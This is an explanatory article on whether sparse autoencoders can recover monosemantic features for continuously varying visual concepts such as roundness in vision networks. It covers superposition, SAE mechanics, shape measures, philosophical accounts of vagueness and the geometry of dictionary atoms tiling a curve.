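# Can monosemantic features be found in vision networks when concepts such as roundness vary continuously?

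## What a monosemantic feature is and how dictionary learning looks for one

Neural networks that recognise images turn each picture into long lists of numbers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent, and some do this by splitting them into features, the units that an analysis method extracts from a network. A feature is monosemantic if it has one meaning, such as "dog snout", and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. Researchers often extract features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns from the first network's numbers without concept labels.

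This method suits concepts that are either present or absent, such as whether a photograph contains a dog. Other concepts vary continuously. A pebble can be more or less round, and an edge can lean at any angle. Researchers disagree about whether one feature can represent such a property or whether the method splits it at arbitrary points. Part of the disagreement is over the word "monosemantic", because one meaning might be one value, one variable or one category.

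### Activations, neurons and directions

A network processes an image in layers, and each layer computes a new list of numbers, called an activation, from the list before it. A vision transformer, a common design for image models, first cuts the image into patches and then computes one activation per patch at each layer. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) train their SAEs on these patch activations. An activation of d numbers specifies a point in d-dimensional space, as two numbers specify a point on a map.

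A neuron is one position in the list, and therefore one axis of that space. A direction is an arrow of length one from the origin. Some directions lie along an axis, but most lie between axes and mix many neurons in fixed proportions. Multiplying an activation and a direction entry by entry and adding the products gives how far the activation extends along that direction. In a layer of two neurons, for example, the activation (3, 4) extends 1.8 + 3.2 = 5 along the direction (0.6, 0.8).

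Neurons were the obvious first candidates for units with a meaning. InceptionV1, a classic vision model, has around 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group to study one by one, as the online journal Distill proposed when it opened a series of articles on the subject. *Zoom In* (2020), an essay in that series, argues that the connections between neurons contain algorithms that people can read. Some neurons did turn out to have a clear meaning. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points to neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1 that detect curves.

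Many other neurons have no single meaning. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a vision model that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) shows a neuron in CLIP, a model that learned from images paired with text, that fires for objects as different as cellphones and rulers. We cannot tell which meaning applies to a new image from how strongly such a neuron fires.

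### Superposition and the linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis moves the search from neurons to directions. It claims that a network stores each concept as a direction, whether or not any neuron lies along it, and adds up the directions of the concepts present. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write the activation h for an input x as

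h(x) ≈ ρ₁(x)w₁ + ρ₂(x)w₂ + …

where w₁ is the direction of the first concept and ρ₁(x) is the amount of that concept in the input. (Papers in this field often call these stored properties "features" too; "concept" keeps them apart from the units that a method extracts.) Elhage and colleagues give a practical reason to expect such an arrangement. A neuron begins by taking a weighted sum of the previous layer's numbers, which lets it read a concept stored along a direction in a single step.

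A space of d dimensions has at most d directions at right angles to one another. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more than d concepts by letting their directions overlap. The overlap can be small in high-dimensional spaces because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If there are more concepts than neurons, each neuron's activation must depend on several concepts, which makes the neuron polysemantic.

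A small example, which Shi and colleagues also use, shows the benefit and the limits of superposition. Three concepts are represented by arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only the first concept is present, in the amount t, measuring the activation along the three arrows gives t, −t/2 and −t/2. Replacing the negative values with zero gives t, 0, 0, which is correct even though three concepts share two dimensions. If the first two concepts are each present in the amount t, the same procedure gives t/2, t/2, 0, which identifies the correct pair but at half its true strength. If all three are present equally, the arrows cancel and the activation is the same as when none is present, so no method can tell those two inputs apart from the activation. Superposition therefore works well only when concepts are sparse, meaning that few of them are present at once.

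Elhage and colleagues observed this in small artificial networks. They trained a network to represent five concepts of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the concepts were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. They said it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

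Polysemantic neurons do not prove that a network uses superposition either. Shi and colleagues start with two concepts whose directions are at right angles, each represented by its own neuron, and rotate both directions by 45 degrees. Both neurons then respond to both concepts, but the directions still do not overlap, and reversing the rotation restores the original representation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, therefore treats superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, not an established fact. This hypothesis inspired dictionary learning, but the review adds that the method can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition.

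### The sparse autoencoder step by step

If an activation is a sum of a few concept directions, one can try to recover those directions from activations alone. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) makes this argument and equates the task with sparse dictionary learning, an older mathematical problem of finding a list of directions such that each data point is a combination of only a few of them. The list is called the dictionary, and each direction is called an atom. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to a one-layer language model, and others then applied the method to vision networks.

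The SAE receives one activation x at a time. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire and several universities, describes how the SAE works in the following notation.

1. The encoder multiplies x by a matrix W. The product xW contains one number for each feature.
2. A function called ReLU replaces every negative number by zero and leaves the rest alone. The result, z = ReLU(xW), is the code. Each entry of z is the strength of one feature, and a feature is active if its strength is above zero.
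3. The decoder multiplies the code by the dictionary D, whose rows are the atoms, each of length one. The product zD is a sum of atoms, each scaled by its feature's strength.
4. Training compares zD with x over a large set of activations and adjusts W and D to lower the loss, ‖x − zD‖² + λR(z).

The first term of the loss, the reconstruction error, is the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second term is the sparsity penalty R(z), weighted by λ. For R(z), Stevens and colleagues use the sum of all the strengths. They also subtract a constant vector before encoding and add it back after decoding, but the method otherwise works the same way.

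Suppose x is exactly s times one atom, and only that atom's feature is active, with strength z. The loss is then (s − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = s − λ/2, or at z = 0 if s is less than λ/2. The penalty therefore reduces every strength and sets the weakest to zero. For a concept that varies by degree, the point at which its feature becomes active depends partly on λ, which the researcher chooses.

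The TopK variant controls sparsity directly by keeping the k largest strengths and setting all others to zero, so it needs no penalty. In the penalty version, the number of active features varies from input to input, and λ influences it only indirectly. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* uses a relative of TopK, with k set to 20, in its experiments on CLIP.

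The other main choice is the dictionary's width, meaning the number of atoms in it. Researchers often state the width as a multiple of the number of dimensions in the activation, and the CLIP experiments use multiples from 1 to 64. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*, a summary of the work by Bricken and colleagues, reports more than 4,000 features from a layer of 512 neurons. There is no rule for choosing the right width, and enlarging the dictionary can replace one feature with several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting.

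Training doesn't name the directions it finds, so researchers interpret a feature by looking at the images or patches where it is strongest. Stevens and colleagues trained a dictionary of 24,576 features on CLIP and found one that responds to views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the patterned pavement of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag, so "Brazil" is a reasonable label. This method shows only the top of a feature's range, which matters much more for brightness than for Brazil because middle levels of brightness are as meaningful as high ones.

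Older methods of finding concepts fit the same scheme, and Bhalla and colleagues treat current approaches to concept recovery in general as forms of sparse coding. Clustering is the most extreme case. Each atom is the centre of a group of activations, and the code has a 1 for the nearest centre and zeros elsewhere. Non-negative matrix factorisation also rebuilds activations as sums of atoms, but it allows no negative entries in the code or the atoms. Of these methods, only clustering forces a feature to be fully on or fully off.

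### What the method assumes about a concept

An SAE assumes that few features are active at once. This matters because, as with the three arrows in a plane, the more features are active together, the harder it is to tell from the activation which ones they are. An SAE also assumes that each feature has one fixed direction, because the decoder can scale an atom or leave it out but can't change its direction.

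Strengths are never negative, so an atom can only add to the reconstruction. This matters for properties with two ends, such as brightness. One feature can represent brightness if the network stores it as an amount above black. If the network stores dark and bright as opposite directions from a middle grey, the SAE needs one feature for each.

Everything in this list allows for concepts that vary continuously. The strength of an active feature is continuous, so it can be 0.3 for one image and 0.31 for the next. The amounts ρ₁(x), ρ₂(x) and so on in the linear representation hypothesis can also take any value. If a network stored roundness as distance along one direction, a single feature whose strength rose with roundness could represent the whole range.

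One atom cannot follow a curve, so it can represent a concept only if the activation moves outward along a straight line as the amount of the concept grows. Bhalla and colleagues describe this as the simplest case of a wider family, in which a concept's activations trace a concept manifold, a low-dimensional and often curved set along which the concept varies smoothly. Whether a particular visual property lies along a line or a curve depends on the network, not on the definition of the SAE.

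### Roundness as a graded concept

A graded concept is a property that things have to a degree, with no natural point at which it begins. Roundness is a convenient example because image analysts have given it formulas, though they have given it more than one. Rasband (2000), in *Circularity*, a plugin for the image-analysis program ImageJ, computes

circularity = 4πA/P²

where A is the area of a shape and P its perimeter. A circle encloses the largest possible area for its perimeter and scores 1; every other shape scores less.

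The second measure compares the area with the length of the shape:

roundness = 4A/(π × major axis²)

The major axis is the long axis of an ellipse fitted to the shape, as in the ImageJ documentation. *Quantification of the morphological characteristics of hESC colonies* (Orozco-Fuentes, Neganova and colleagues, 2019) defines both quantities this way for the nuclei of human stem cells and notes that the second is insensitive to irregular borders.

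Sources use these names differently. *Shape descriptors*, the page of another ImageJ plugin, lists 4πA/P² as "form factor" and uses "roundness" for the measure that uses the axis. *CellFluxRL* (Wu, Su and colleagues, 2026), a paper on generating images of cells, uses "roundness" for 4πA/P².

An ellipse 4 units long and 2 wide has an area of 2π, about 6.28, and a perimeter of about 9.69. Its circularity is 4π × 6.28 / 9.69², or 0.84, and its roundness is 4 × 6.28 / (π × 4²), or 0.50. A square with sides of 2 has an area of 4 and a perimeter of 8, so its circularity is 0.79. The average squared distance of the square's points from a line through its centre is the same whichever way the line runs, so an ellipse fitted to that spread is a circle. If the circle has the same area as the square, the square's roundness is exactly 1. The same arithmetic gives the values for some other simple shapes.

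| Shape | 4πA/P² | 4A/(π × major axis²) |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ellipse, 1.5:1 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| Ellipse, 2:1 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Regular hexagon | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Square | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Equilateral triangle | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The 2:1 ellipse is rounder than the square by circularity, but much less round by the other measure. This reversal does not depend on how an ellipse is fitted to the square. Even with the square's diagonal as the major axis, the square scores 0.64, compared with 0.50 for the 2:1 ellipse. The second measure registers only elongation, so it does not even separate a triangle from a circle. Elongation, corners and ragged edges all lower circularity. *How not to be a Circle* (2017), an article on shape measurement, similarly distinguishes elongation from irregularity of the boundary as ways a shape can depart from a circle.

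Circularity and roundness also differ in real images. Orozco-Fuentes and colleagues traced cell nuclei by hand in 19 colonies and reported average circularities of 0.82 to 0.86 and average roundness values of 0.66 to 0.72. The typical nucleus was about 1.5 times as long as it was wide. A smooth ellipse of that shape would have a roundness of 0.67, in line with their figures, but a circularity of 0.94. The traced nuclei presumably have lower circularity because their outlines are uneven.

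Both measures change smoothly as one shape deforms into another, and neither has a threshold above which a shape counts as round. A feature has one strength for each input, so it can rank the ellipse and the square in only one order, and its strength cannot rise with both measures. Anyone who reports a "roundness feature" in a vision network has to establish which quantity its strength follows. The network may instead have learned elongation and corners as separate concepts, with no direction for roundness.

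## The argument from roundness and the replies to it

In *Representational Difference Explanations*, Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) use roundness to question whether researchers can split a vision network into monosemantic features at all. The paper introduces a method for finding images that one network treats as similar and another does not. The roundness argument is in an appendix on the weaknesses of dictionary learning, the approach they compare with their own. It is a thought experiment, and they did not search a network for a roundness feature.

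### The steps of the argument

The argument starts with a thought experiment involving a set of shapes that change gradually from squares to circles, and a direction in activation space that encodes roundness. It then proceeds in six steps.

1. A monosemantic feature has a single, unambiguous meaning.
2. A roundness feature responds to all round objects, and most strongly to circles.
3. This range of objects is too ambiguous for a single meaning, so the feature is not monosemantic.
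4. The objects are too similar to count as unrelated, so the feature is not polysemantic either.
5. To get monosemantic features, we would have to replace the roundness feature with several others, each of which responds only to one well-defined shape.
6. It is unclear where the boundaries between those features should lie, and how many of them a person could make sense of.

In the appendix, Kondapaneni and colleagues conclude only that this raises questions about whether monosemanticity is feasible. In the main text, they call it "likely infeasible" for comparing networks, where two dictionaries might divide the range of roundness at different points.

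They acknowledge that their own method has the same difficulty. It defines a concept as a small set of similar images, which the user sees as a grid of 9 to 25 pictures, and such grids would also split roundness into sub-concepts. Dictionary learning is arguably better suited to roundness because a direction, unlike a grid of pictures, comes with a strength.

### Three meanings of "monosemantic"

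Step 3 depends on whether "a single meaning" means one value, one variable or one category. An ellipse twice as long as it is wide illustrates the difference. Its circularity is 0.84, while a circle's is 1.

| One meaning is | The roundness feature is active for | Its response to the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| One value | Circles only | None |
| One variable | Any shape with some roundness, more strongly the rounder it is | Weaker than for a circle |
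| One category | Everything that counts as round | Depends on where the category ends |

If having one meaning requires a feature to represent a single value, step 3 holds and steps 5 and 6 follow. But this standard is very strict. Circularity can take infinitely many values, so each feature in a finite set has to cover a range. Even a "circle" feature needs some tolerance, because a circle made of pixels is not perfectly round. In practice, a one-value feature represents a narrow category, and the same would be true for brightness, size or any other continuous property.

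If "one meaning" means one variable, step 3 fails. The feature's strength measures how round a shape is, much as a thermometer measures a single quantity across a range of values. There is nothing to split, so the questions in step 6 do not arise. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, comes close to this meaning by defining features as units that cannot be disentangled into simpler, distinct factors. Roundness would qualify unless the network represents it as a mixture of, say, elongation and corners.

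If one meaning is one category, step 3 fails too, because round things can form a single category however much they differ. Step 5 then requires only one feature, but part of step 6 still holds, since that feature needs a boundary. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a measure of this kind, the share of a feature's top images that belong to the most common class. The score depends heavily on the choice of categories. If the top images were equal numbers of coins, wheels, plates and balls, a roundness feature would score 25 per cent, although every object is round.

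Kondapaneni and colleagues seem to mean something close to one value, since they require features that react only to well-defined shapes. O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, came to the opposite conclusion about a similar case. They took the 100 images that most strongly activate one neuron in Inception V3, an image classifier, and found many kinds of elliptical shape. When they grouped the images by the distance between their activations, they got a single group and called the neuron monosemantic.

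The grouping by O'Mahony and colleagues also shows that step 6 is a practical problem. Another neuron in the same layer responds to underwater scenes, including pictures of scuba divers. At the team's usual distance threshold, the images fell into two groups, one for general scenes and one for divers. At a higher threshold, the images formed a single group. Researchers tune this threshold, so the number of meanings depends partly on their choice. The team took the case as a hint that concepts vary continuously in activation space.

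The argument from roundness also depends on which version of the linear representation hypothesis is used. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) describes a version in which each activation is a sum of fixed vectors, one for each concept in a set. A concept is either in the set or not, so this version can only express a lower degree of roundness as a different concept. The version Shi and colleagues use multiplies each direction by an amount, so one direction can represent different degrees of roundness.

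### Vague words and regions of a quality space

Kondapaneni and colleagues say that roundness is "too ambiguous" to be monosemantic. Philosophers distinguish ambiguity from vagueness. "Bank" is ambiguous because it can mean a financial institution or the side of a river, with no cases in between. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* (2002), a term is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases, as "tall" does.

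A polysemantic neuron resembles an ambiguous word, but "round" is vague rather than ambiguous. Step 3 therefore holds only if vagueness prevents a term from having a single meaning, and we do not normally think it does. "Tall", for example, has one meaning even though nobody can say at what height tallness begins.

Concepts can have borderline cases too. *Vagueness* (Varzi, 2003) gives the example of baldness, since the concept doesn't specify an exact number of hairs. But a measured quantity, such as the number of hairs or a circularity of 0.84, has no borderline cases. A feature that tracks circularity therefore avoids the vagueness that a feature for the category "round" inherits from the word.

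Human judgement cannot settle where such a category ends. *Finding Fuzziness in Neural Network Models of Language Processing* (2021) describes an experiment in which the linguist William Labov showed people drawings of cups, mugs and bowls. Participants named the typical ones consistently but disagreed about the intermediate ones. In another experiment, people who repeated a test after a few weeks often changed their answers about borderline cases, such as whether a tomato is a fruit. Labels for "round" would probably be just as unstable near the boundary.

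One way to model this is to let the boundary vary. *Vagueness*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, gives the example of a threshold for "tall" drawn from a bell curve centred on 180 cm, with a standard deviation of 5 cm. The probability of counting as tall is 0.16 at 175 cm, 0.50 at 180 cm and 0.84 at 185 cm. "Tall" is still a single category even though it has no sharp boundary.

Dividing roundness into more features might not help. If we add a "borderline round" feature between "round" and "not round", we replace one boundary with two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers deny that the new boundaries would be vague too, while others hold that "borderline" behaves like any other vague word. If the second group is right, we can't answer step 6 by adding more features.

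The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors offers a more geometric account, in which concepts are regions of a space whose dimensions are qualities such as size or colour. Shaikh, Zemljič and colleagues (2022), in *The Conceptual VAE*, give it a mathematical form. A crisp concept is a convex region, which means that anything between two members is also a member. On a single dimension, a convex region is an unbroken interval, such as all circularities from 0.8 to 1. A fuzzy concept instead gives each point z a degree of membership c(z) between 0 and 1, with

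c(pz + (1 − p)z′) ≥ c(z)^p × c(z′)^(1−p)

for any two points z and z′ and any p between 0 and 1. It follows that a point between two others belongs to the concept at least as much as the weaker of the two. Membership can rise to a peak and fall away, but it cannot fall and then rise again.

In these terms, a perfect circle is a point, roundness is a dimension, and "round" is a region. Step 3 amounts to the objection that roundness, which is a dimension, is not a point.

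Convexity also gives some support to step 4. Round shapes occupy a continuous range of the circularity scale, whereas no familiar scale of objects runs from cat faces to car fronts. But this test only works in a space of qualities. In activation space, a feature of a standard SAE is active on one side of a flat boundary, and any point between two points on that side is also on that side. Every such feature therefore covers a convex region, even if it is polysemantic.

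The flat boundary matters for step 5 because, if the shapes from square to circle lay along a straight line in activation space, no standard SAE feature could respond to the middle of the series and ignore both ends. For intermediate shapes to have separate features, either the shapes must lie along a curve or the features must compete, as in the TopK variant. Some other kinds of unit are less restricted. A radial basis function unit, for example, responds most strongly at one point and less as the distance from it grows. *Conceptual Spaces for Cognitive Architectures* (2017) applies Gärdenfors's theory to networks of these units.

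### Can strength measure the degree of roundness?

The simplest reply is to accept the one-variable meaning and let a feature's strength represent the degree of the concept. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) argue in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that some features need several dimensions, but they also give an example of a graded feature that needs only one. It assigns each whole number in a text the value of that number.

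In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) sets two conditions for part of a model to represent a concept. The part must be active for instances of the concept, and removing or changing it must alter the role that the concept plays in the model's predictions. One of his examples is a graded quantity. The variable m in Newton's theory represents mass because a larger m predicts a stronger gravitational pull. By analogy, raising the strength of a roundness feature should make the network behave as if the shape were rounder. Setting it to zero is harder to interpret, because the result could mean "no shape" or "a shape with no roundness".

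Shaikh and colleagues show that a network can learn a dimension along which shape varies smoothly. They trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and redraws the image from them, on simple pictures of coloured shapes labelled by colour, size, shape and position. The training tied each kind of label to one of the numbers. They then encoded a large red circle and changed only the shape number. The redrawn shape changed gradually from a triangle to a circle to a square.

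This supports the reply, but the number does not measure roundness. Circularity rises from the triangle to the circle and falls again towards the square, and the measure based on elongation does not distinguish the three shapes. An SAE is also trained without labels that assign shape to one dimension. The experiment shows that one number can represent a graded property, but not that an SAE will find roundness in a network trained for something else.

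A more serious difficulty with using strength in this way is that a feature's strength is a single number, which may depend on more than the degree of the concept. Suppose strength is the product of a shape's roundness r and an intensity a, which is higher when the shape is large, clear or easy for the network to recognise. A faint but perfect circle with r = 1 and a = 0.5 then gives the feature the same strength as a clear, half-round shape with r = 0.5 and a = 1. Even if the feature responds only to roundness, we cannot read the degree of roundness from its strength.

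In discussing vagueness, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes absolute borderline cases, which no inquiry could settle, from cases that are borderline only relative to a particular way of settling them. The faint circle is a relative borderline case because a better photograph would remove the doubt. The half-round shape may stay borderline however well we see it.

Kondapaneni and colleagues found some evidence that a network's confidence affects concept strength. They applied non-negative matrix factorisation to small networks trained on handwritten 3s, 5s and 8s. The concept strengths were smaller and noisier for images that the less accurate network was less certain about. This makes the worry plausible for a roundness feature but doesn't confirm it, because the experiment used digits and a different dictionary method.

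Contrast could have the same effect. If higher contrast lengthens an activation vector without changing its direction, every positive feature strength rises in proportion. To show that a feature tracks roundness, an experiment has to vary roundness while holding size and contrast constant, then vary size and contrast while holding roundness constant.

### A concept that is rarely absent

Every closed shape, even a triangle, has some roundness. This fits poorly with the assumption that few concepts are present at once. If the strength of a roundness feature followed circularity, the feature would be active for every closed shape, whereas a feature for dogs is zero for most images.

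How serious this is depends partly on the data. In the imagined series from squares to circles, every image contains a shape, so roundness is always present. In photographs, many patches show sky, grass or cloth and have no outline to measure. Engels and colleagues allow for this by defining a feature as a function on only some of the inputs, which is active wherever it is defined, whatever its value. An SAE uses a strength of zero for both "no shape here" and the lowest degree of roundness, so it can't distinguish the two.

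The sparsity rule allows a feature to be active for every input. The SAE in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* has 16,384 features and keeps the 16 strongest for each input, so the average feature is active for about one input in a thousand. A feature that was always active would take up one of the 16 places every time. But shapes vary continuously in size, brightness, contrast, orientation and elongation as well as roundness. If each of these properties took a place for every shape, there would be much less room for other features.

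An SAE can avoid some of this sparsity penalty if the constant vector it adds to every reconstruction includes the average amount of roundness. The feature would then only have to represent roundness above that average. But feature strengths cannot be negative, so shapes less round than average would need a second feature, and the constant would also add roundness to patches that contain no shape. The sparsity penalty therefore discourages a single roundness feature but does not rule it out.

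### Features with more than one dimension

The problem of mixed strengths disappears if a feature can have two dimensions. Let u and v be two directions at right angles, for round and angular, and let the network store a shape as

a × (r × u + (1 − r) × v)

The faint circle now has the coordinates (0.5, 0), and the clear half-round shape has (0.5, 0.5). The sum of the coordinates is the intensity a, and the first coordinate divided by the sum is the roundness r. Size, contrast and confidence may still be mixed together in a, but they no longer interfere with r.

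In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah explains why the linear representation hypothesis allows multidimensional features. He says that earlier writing, including his team's own, confused the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly. He considers linearity the deeper claim. It requires that features combine by addition and that scaling a feature changes its intensity. In a multidimensional feature, each possible meaning lies along its own ray from the origin, and intensity changes with distance along the ray.

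Given Olah's account, the simple reply that strength represents degree works if an ellipse is, for the network in question, a less intense case of the same thing as a circle. A single direction is then enough. In a network where an ellipse has a different meaning from a circle, roundness has to change the angle of the activation, and strength is free to represent intensity.

Olah adds that each ray behaves like a one-dimensional feature with one fixed meaning. There are infinitely many rays, and none is privileged. This would explain why the boundaries in step 6 seem arbitrary, because someone who insists on single directions has to pick a few rays from a continuous range. If the whole range counts as one feature, step 5 is unnecessary.

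Olah is cautious about how to tell one multidimensional feature from several one-dimensional features that occur together. Continuity would be some evidence for a single multidimensional feature, for instance if a network placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, or a rounded square between the square and the circle. He also warns that a network may bend a range of meanings into extra dimensions to keep neighbouring points apart, so a two-dimensional plot would leave out part of the structure. The team asks readers to treat these notes like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, and Olah is not confident that the definitions will last.

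Engels and colleagues, whose work prompted Olah's note, give an exact test for whether a feature with several dimensions is more than a collection of simpler ones. A feature f is reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts, a and b, that meet at least one of two conditions.

- The parts are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Their example is the latitude and longitude of places.
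- The distribution is a mixture of two parts that do not overlap, one of which has fewer dimensions. Their example is the breed of a dog, if each breed has its own axis.

A feature that meets neither condition under any rotation and shift is irreducible. Real data rarely fit such definitions exactly, so the paper also uses two scores. The first is the smallest amount of information that the two parts share across all rotations. The second is the largest fraction of points that fall in a narrow band around a line. An irreducible feature should score high on the first and low on the second. The paper reports features, found with SAEs, that arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Both are language models, so these results do not show how vision networks store shape.

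In the roundness example, if a is the same for every shape, the points (ar, a(1 − r)) lie on a straight segment, and the feature reduces to one dimension. If a and r vary continuously and independently, the points fill a wedge that widens away from the origin. No rotation makes the coordinates independent, because the range of one always depends on the value of the other, and no single line holds a positive share of the points. The test therefore classes the feature as irreducible, even though it combines two unrelated variables, roundness and intensity. This happens because the test allows rotations and shifts but not a conversion to angle and distance.

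Engels and colleagues revise the superposition hypothesis to match. An activation x is the sum

x = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …

where each f is a short list of numbers and each V is a matrix that places the list in activation space, nearly at right angles to the others. If each list has only one entry, this is the original hypothesis.

An ordinary SAE can't return such a feature as a single unit, because each of its atoms is one direction. Engels and colleagues argue that it is also unlikely to use the fewest possible atoms. Two atoms could span a two-dimensional feature, but both would then usually have to be active, which the sparsity penalty discourages. A large dictionary is more likely to learn many atoms that point in different directions within the same plane. If a network stored roundness and intensity in this way, the sparsity penalty might well lead an SAE to cut roundness into pieces that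 don't exist in the network.

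## Theory and artificial data: how a sparse code divides a continuum

For simple shapes, we can calculate whether a sparse code cuts a continuous range into pieces, and into how many. The simplest useful shape is a circle. Suppose a network represents a cyclic property, such as the angle of an edge, as a point on a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin of a plane, and that every point on the circle is equally common. No single atom can represent every point on the circle, so a dictionary needs several.

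### Covering a circle with atoms

Place n atoms at equal angles around the circle and allow only one active feature per point. The nearest atom rebuilds a point best. If the angle between them is φ, the best strength is cos φ and the remaining squared error is sin²φ. Each atom covers the points up to π/n on either side of it (in radians, where 2π is a full turn). Averaging sin²φ over that range gives a mean squared error of

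1/2 − (n/4π) sin(2π/n)

Every point has a squared length of 1, and the error is about 18 per cent of this with 4 atoms, 5.0 per cent with 8 and 0.6 per cent with 24. For large n the error is close to π²/(3n²), so doubling the number of atoms cuts it to about a quarter. The error falls below 1 per cent at 19 atoms and below 0.1 per cent at 58.

If two features may be active at once, four atoms that point east, north, west and south can rebuild every point exactly. For example, a point at 30 degrees is 0.87 of the east atom plus 0.5 of the north atom. Three atoms are also enough, but their strengths must be larger.

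| Atoms | Mean squared error with one active | Mean sum of strengths for exact rebuilding with two active |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.29 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 0.050 | 1.05 |
| 24 | 0.006 | 1.01 |

The last column, which equals (n/π) tan(π/n), matters for SAEs that penalise the sum of the strengths. A point between two atoms needs strengths that add up to more than 1, because the atoms point in different directions and partly cancel. The excess shrinks as the atoms move closer together. The penalty therefore favours 8 atoms over 4, even though 4 would rebuild the circle perfectly, but it favours 24 over 8 much more weakly.

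The number of pieces therefore depends on the error and sparsity the researcher allows, not on the circle itself. The boundaries are arbitrary too, because turning all the atoms by the same angle changes nothing in the table. With eight atoms and one active, the boundaries could lie at 22.5 degrees, 67.5 degrees and so on, or all of them could lie ten degrees further along. Kondapaneni and colleagues are right that, for a circle with evenly spread data, nothing determines where one feature should end and the next begin.

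With 24 atoms on the circle, neighbours are 15 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.97 (identical directions have a similarity of 1, and perpendicular ones 0). Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, explain why atoms this similar need not interfere. They measure the interference between two features as the product of three factors: the overlap of their directions, how often they are active together, and the average product of their strengths when they are. The directions of neighbouring atoms overlap almost completely, but if only one atom is active per point, the second factor is zero and so is the interference.

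### When splitting stops

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, asks whether a dictionary's features keep splitting as it grows. He studies ideal codes, which use the best possible strengths for each input rather than those a trained encoder produces. Suppose a point activates two atoms and the dictionary has room for more. A new atom aimed at the point rebuilds it equally well with less total strength, so adding it lowers the loss. Adding atoms keeps lowering the loss until every ray of data (a direction from the SAE's constant vector along which data lie) has its own atom.

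The number of atoms needed depends on the number of rays, the constant vector and the penalty. Dorrell sets the penalty at 2λ times the sum of the strengths and proves that another atom can help only if the code's error at some point exceeds λ. On a perfect circle, a code with n atoms has an error of λ/cos(π/n) at a point midway between two of them. This is always more than λ, but with 24 atoms the excess is under 1 per cent. Further splitting always helps on such a circle, but the gain soon becomes tiny.

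In Dorrell's theory, an optimal dictionary also cannot contain both a broad "round" feature and a narrow "circle" feature that is active only when "round" is. If the two atoms are at right angles and a circle activates both with strength 1, the strengths add up to 2. A single atom pointing along the sum of the two directions reconstructs the same activation with a strength of 1.41. The dictionary does better if the "circle" atom alone represents circles and the "round" feature stays at zero for them, which researchers call feature absorption.

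Absorption makes a feature's range harder to interpret. If a "round" feature responded to ovals and pebbles but not to perfect circles, the network would seem not to treat circles as round, even though the SAE caused the gap. Dorrell checked a trained SAE for GPT-2 small, a language model, and found no pair among about 3,700 features that broke his condition. The test involved no graded visual property, but it suggests that real SAEs come close enough to the optimum for the theory to apply.

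### Two ends and uneven data

Roundness has two ends, unlike the angle of an edge. Dorrell shows that if a network stores such a property along a straight line, an optimal dictionary needs at most two atoms for it, however wide the dictionary is. When the penalty is small, one atom is enough if more than half of the data have the lowest value; otherwise, the dictionary uses two atoms that point in opposite directions, and the constant vector lies at the median.

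For roundness, the outcome would depend on how many patches contain a shape. If most contain none and the network gives them all the lowest value, one feature can cover the whole range. If most contain shapes, we should expect one feature for "rounder than usual" and another for "less round than usual". The data determine the boundary between these two features, so it is not arbitrary in the way the boundaries on a circle are, but training the SAE on pictures of coins instead of leaves would still move it.

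A network might instead store roundness along an arc, such as a quarter circle from a direction for angular shapes to a direction for round ones. With one active feature and no constant vector, this needs a quarter as many atoms as the full circle for the same error. The error is 0.18 with one atom, 0.050 with two and 0.006 with six. Unlike on the full circle, rotating the tiling increases the error, because the arc has ends. Two atoms put the boundary at 45 degrees, and three put the boundaries at 30 and 60. But the boundaries move whenever the number of atoms changes, and the shapes don't change abruptly at 45 degrees.

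Subtracting a constant vector reduces the need for tiles on such an arc. If the SAE subtracts the average of the quarter circle, the remaining shallow curve is nearly a straight line through the new origin. Two opposite atoms, with one active at a time, then rebuild the arc with an error of 0.008, almost as low as with six tiles. An SAE therefore gains much less from tiling a gently curved property with two ends than from tiling a full circle.

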